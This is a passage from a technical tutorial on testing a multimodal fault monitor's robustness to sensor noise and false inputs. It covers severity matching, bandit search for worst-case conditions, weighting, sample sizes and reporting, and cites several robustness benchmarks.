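One solution is to match the size of the changes. *Diverse via bounded Agreement* (2026) multiplies the noise by a different factor for each source. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) expresses noise as a percentage of the largest value allowed, and found a robot's movement commands more fragile than its inputs. Noise of 2.5% in the commands cut one policy's success rate to 52.4%, and 5% made it fail completely. This ranking depends partly on the scale, because a 5% error in a movement can make a gripper miss a cup,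 while 5% noise in an image is easy to see through.

Another solution is to choose perturbations that do equal harm to each source when it is used alone. *On the Benefits of Early Fusion in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2020) took a step in this direction. After testing sound and images separately, it set the signal-to-noise ratio to 0.5 for sound and 0.25 for images so that both would contribute about equally.

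For the pump monitor, the tester trains a separate classifier on each source and adds noise until the classifier has lost a chosen share $q$ of its accuracy above chance. If $a_i(s)$ is the accuracy of source $i$ alone at noise strength $s$, the tester looks for the strength at which

$$\frac{a_i(0) - a_i(s)}{a_i(0) - 0.25} = q .$$

| Source alone | Clean | Severity 1 ($q = 1/4$) | Severity 2 ($q = 1/2$) | Severity 3 ($q = 3/4$) |
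|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 73% | 61% | 49% | 37% |
| Microphone | 65% | 55% | 45% | 35% |
| Log | 57% | 49% | 41% | 33% |

The tester does this on recordings outside the test set and then keeps the strengths the same for every system under test. A similar separation helps with training. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) train models only on faults that don't count towards the score.

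The scale depends on the classifiers, since a different camera classifier might tolerate more blur. It also doesn't measure how the classifiers fail. If two sources are each right 45% of the time but only one is confident when it is wrong, that one will probably do more harm to the fused result. The scale also doesn't work for a source that is useful only in combination with another, because that source alone is no more accurate than guessing.

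Some accuracy curves are also too steep to match. In *LIBERO-MOR*, the policy UniVLA completed 79% of tasks without a perturbation but only 4% with the mildest motion blur, so its performance had already collapsed at the lowest of the three severities. Finally, equally harmful perturbations may not be equally likely. Loud noise may reach the microphone every day, while equally harmful dirt on the lens may take years to build up.

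### Searching for the worst condition

Running the remaining 64 conditions in full would take another 25,600 runs. A search can find the most harmful ones with fewer runs by treating the choice of condition as a multi-armed bandit problem. It divides a limited number of runs between exploring the conditions and repeating the most harmful one found so far.

*RobustVLA* uses a bandit algorithm to choose perturbations for training:

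1. For each perturbation $i$, keep an estimate $r_i$ of its harm and a count $N_i$ of its uses. The harm is the increase in the model's loss compared with the clean version of the same input.
2. At step $n$, give each perturbation the score

$$r_i + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{N_i}} .$$

3. Apply the perturbation with the highest score.
4. Train the model on the result, update $r_i$ and $N_i$, and repeat.

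The first term favours perturbations that have done harm, and the second favours those that have been tried few times. Guo and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1. Their pseudocode updates the estimate with the negative of the loss. Taken literally, this would favour the least harmful perturbation, so the formula is the better guide.

Average success under 17 perturbations was 76.6% with the bandit, 69.3% with the same training but no bandit, and 62.6% for the original policy. These results show that the bandit selected useful training examples, but not that it found the worst perturbation.

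To use the algorithm for testing, the tester leaves out the training and scores harm as 1 whenever a right answer becomes wrong and 0 when the system abstains. *RobustVLA* counts only recent uses because the model changes during training. The pump monitor doesn't change, so a plain average over all runs works better.

Suppose that after 1,000 runs, condition A has an average harm of 0.30 from 100 trials and condition B has 0.20 from 20. Their scores are

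$$0.30 + \sqrt{\tfrac{6.91}{100}} = 0.56, \qquad 0.20 + \sqrt{\tfrac{6.91}{20}} = 0.79 .$$

The search tries B next, although A looks worse so far. If B's average stays at 0.20 and no other condition scores higher, the search returns to A after 33 more trials.

The worst result from a search overstates the harm because it is partly due to chance. If the monitor's true accuracy were 60% in all 64 conditions and each condition were tested on its own 50 recordings, the lowest measured accuracy would typically be about 44%. The tester therefore reruns the worst few conditions on recordings the search hasn't used and reports only the new results.

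### Weighting the conditions

A single overall score requires a weight for every condition. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, tests AI agents that use tools, and sets the weights by hand. The strength of a change in wording is the sum of the weights of the edits applied:

$$\varepsilon = \sum_i w_i \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{edit } i \text{ applied}] .$$

Tool faults are also weighted. At the medium level, 17.5% of tool calls fail, and timeouts and rate limits each account for a quarter of the failures. The heavy level raises the rate to 27.5% and adds new faults, such as failures that spread from one tool to others. If an agent does worse at the heavy level, we can't tell from the score whether the higher failure rate or the new faults were responsible.

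*LIBERO-MOR* gives each of its 22 perturbation types the same weight, so groups with more types count for more. Ten types affect vision and two affect the environment, which makes vision 45% of the score and the environment 9%. The published group scores make it possible to recalculate the overall score with other weights and compare the results. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Policy | Equal weight per type | Equal weight per group | Language only |
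|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 62.7 | 66.3 | 66.7 |
| TBD-VLA | 59.5 | 60.3 | 53.2 |
| CogACT | 58.3 | 60.0 | 55.2 |
| AVA-VLA | 49.7 | 50.4 | 43.8 |
| UniVLA | 39.7 | 44.2 | 46.0 |

Weighting each group equally leaves the ranking unchanged. But if the weights reflect a user who mainly expects badly worded instructions, CogACT overtakes TBD-VLA and UniVLA overtakes AVA-VLA. Chen and colleagues defend equal weights as transparent and recommend checking the separate results for the conditions the reader expects.

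If the factory has records of its faults, the tester can weight the accuracy under each condition by how often that condition occurs. Suppose the inputs are clean 95% of the time (accuracy 80%), the camera is noisy 4% of the time (75%) and the log is false 1% of the time (69%). The expected accuracy is then 79.7%. This is a fair estimate of everyday performance, but it doesn't show that accuracy drops 11 points when the log is false.

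Windmann and colleagues avoid this by scoring each forecasting model on the worst of eight faults. They report the error on clean inputs, the error under the worst fault and the ratio of the two. On wind-turbine data, two networks slightly outperformed a third on clean inputs, but the third had the lowest error under its worst fault.

### How many cases?

If the monitor answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent cases correctly, the 95% interval extends on either side by about

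$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{400}} \approx 0.039 .$$

With 400 cases, an accuracy of 80% is therefore uncertain by about 4 points either way.

To measure a drop, the tester runs the same cases with and without the fault. Suppose $b = 30$ right answers turn wrong and $c = 10$ wrong answers turn right. The drop and its interval are

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = 0.05 \pm 0.031 .$$

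If the tester instead used 400 cases for the clean condition and a different 400 for the fault, the accuracies of 80% and 75% would give

$$0.05 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.75 \times 0.25}{400}} = 0.05 \pm 0.058 .$$

The paired interval runs from 1.9 to 8.1 points, so this condition meets the 10-point limit. The interval from separate samples runs from −0.8 to 10.8 points, so it establishes neither that the condition meets the limit nor that the fault does harm. Pairing narrows the interval because a case that is easy or hard in both runs no longer adds to the uncertainty.

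Kang and colleagues use McNemar's test, which counts only the answers that change. If the fault had no effect, each of the 40 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur 0.2% of the time.

A tester who checks many conditions for harm will find some by chance. Kang and colleagues correct for this with Holm's method, which compares the smallest of $m$ such probabilities with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on. The result of 0.2% would pass the first step with 12 conditions, where the threshold is 0.42%, but not with 60, where it is 0.08%.

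The pass criterion needs no such correction, since the monitor has to meet the limit in all 12 conditions. But a good monitor can fail by chance. Suppose the true drop is 5 points in every condition and a tenth of the answers change. With 400 cases per condition, the monitor has an 89% chance of passing each condition but, if the results are independent, only a 26% chance of passing all 12. With 800 cases per condition, the chance of passing all 12 rises to 94%.

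The tester therefore uses 800 recordings for the clean condition and for each of the 12 single-source faults, and 400 for each of the 48 pairs, for a total of 29,600 runs. The tester searches for the worst conditions on half of the recordings and reruns those conditions on the other half.

*ReliabilityBench* shows how too few runs can make a comparison unreliable. It reports that rate limits did the most harm of any fault, with a success rate 2.5 points below that of mixed faults. That is a difference of two runs, 75 successes out of 80 against 77 out of 80. Each set of 80 runs covers only 20 different tasks, because two agents attempted each task twice.

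Repeated runs of similar cases add less information than new cases. If $m$ recordings come from each pump and their results have a correlation of $\rho$, $n$ recordings are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 20 recordings from each of 40 pumps and a correlation of 0.1, the 800 recordings would be worth about 276, so it is better to record more pumps. For the same reason, Kang and colleagues average up to three random versions of each damaged input before they calculate intervals, instead of counting them as separate cases.

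The clean and damaged scores also have to be calculated on the same cases. Kang and colleagues removed about a fifth of the damaged images and sounds because people could no longer interpret them, but kept all 273 questions for the clean score. If the removed cases were harder or easier than the rest, the measured drop partly reflects the change in cases.

### The report

In this invented example, the monitor meets the limit for noise but not for a false log. The developers could narrow their claim to noise, but because they would be doing so after seeing the results, they should test the new claim on new recordings. The report gives 95% intervals for the scores that determine whether the monitor passes.

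| What to report | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Clean score | 80.0% ± 2.8; 79.8% with the operators at zero strength |
| Each source alone | Camera 73%, microphone 65%, log 57% |
| Each condition | All 61 listed separately. Largest drop from noise in one source: 5.0 ± 2.2 points (camera, severity 3), pass. Drop from a false log: 11.0 ± 2.7 points, fail |
| Worst case found | Wrong answers in 62% ± 4.8 of 400 new cases (false log, severity 3 noise in the other two sources) |
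| Recovery | After 10 seconds of noise, half the runs return to normal within 4 seconds; 3% don't return within a minute |
| Abstention | 3% with clean sources, pass; 46% when all three sources disagree, fail |
| Not tested | Optimised attacks, two false sources that agree, faults in the lens or microphone, noise lasting over 10 seconds in the recovery test, other types of pump |
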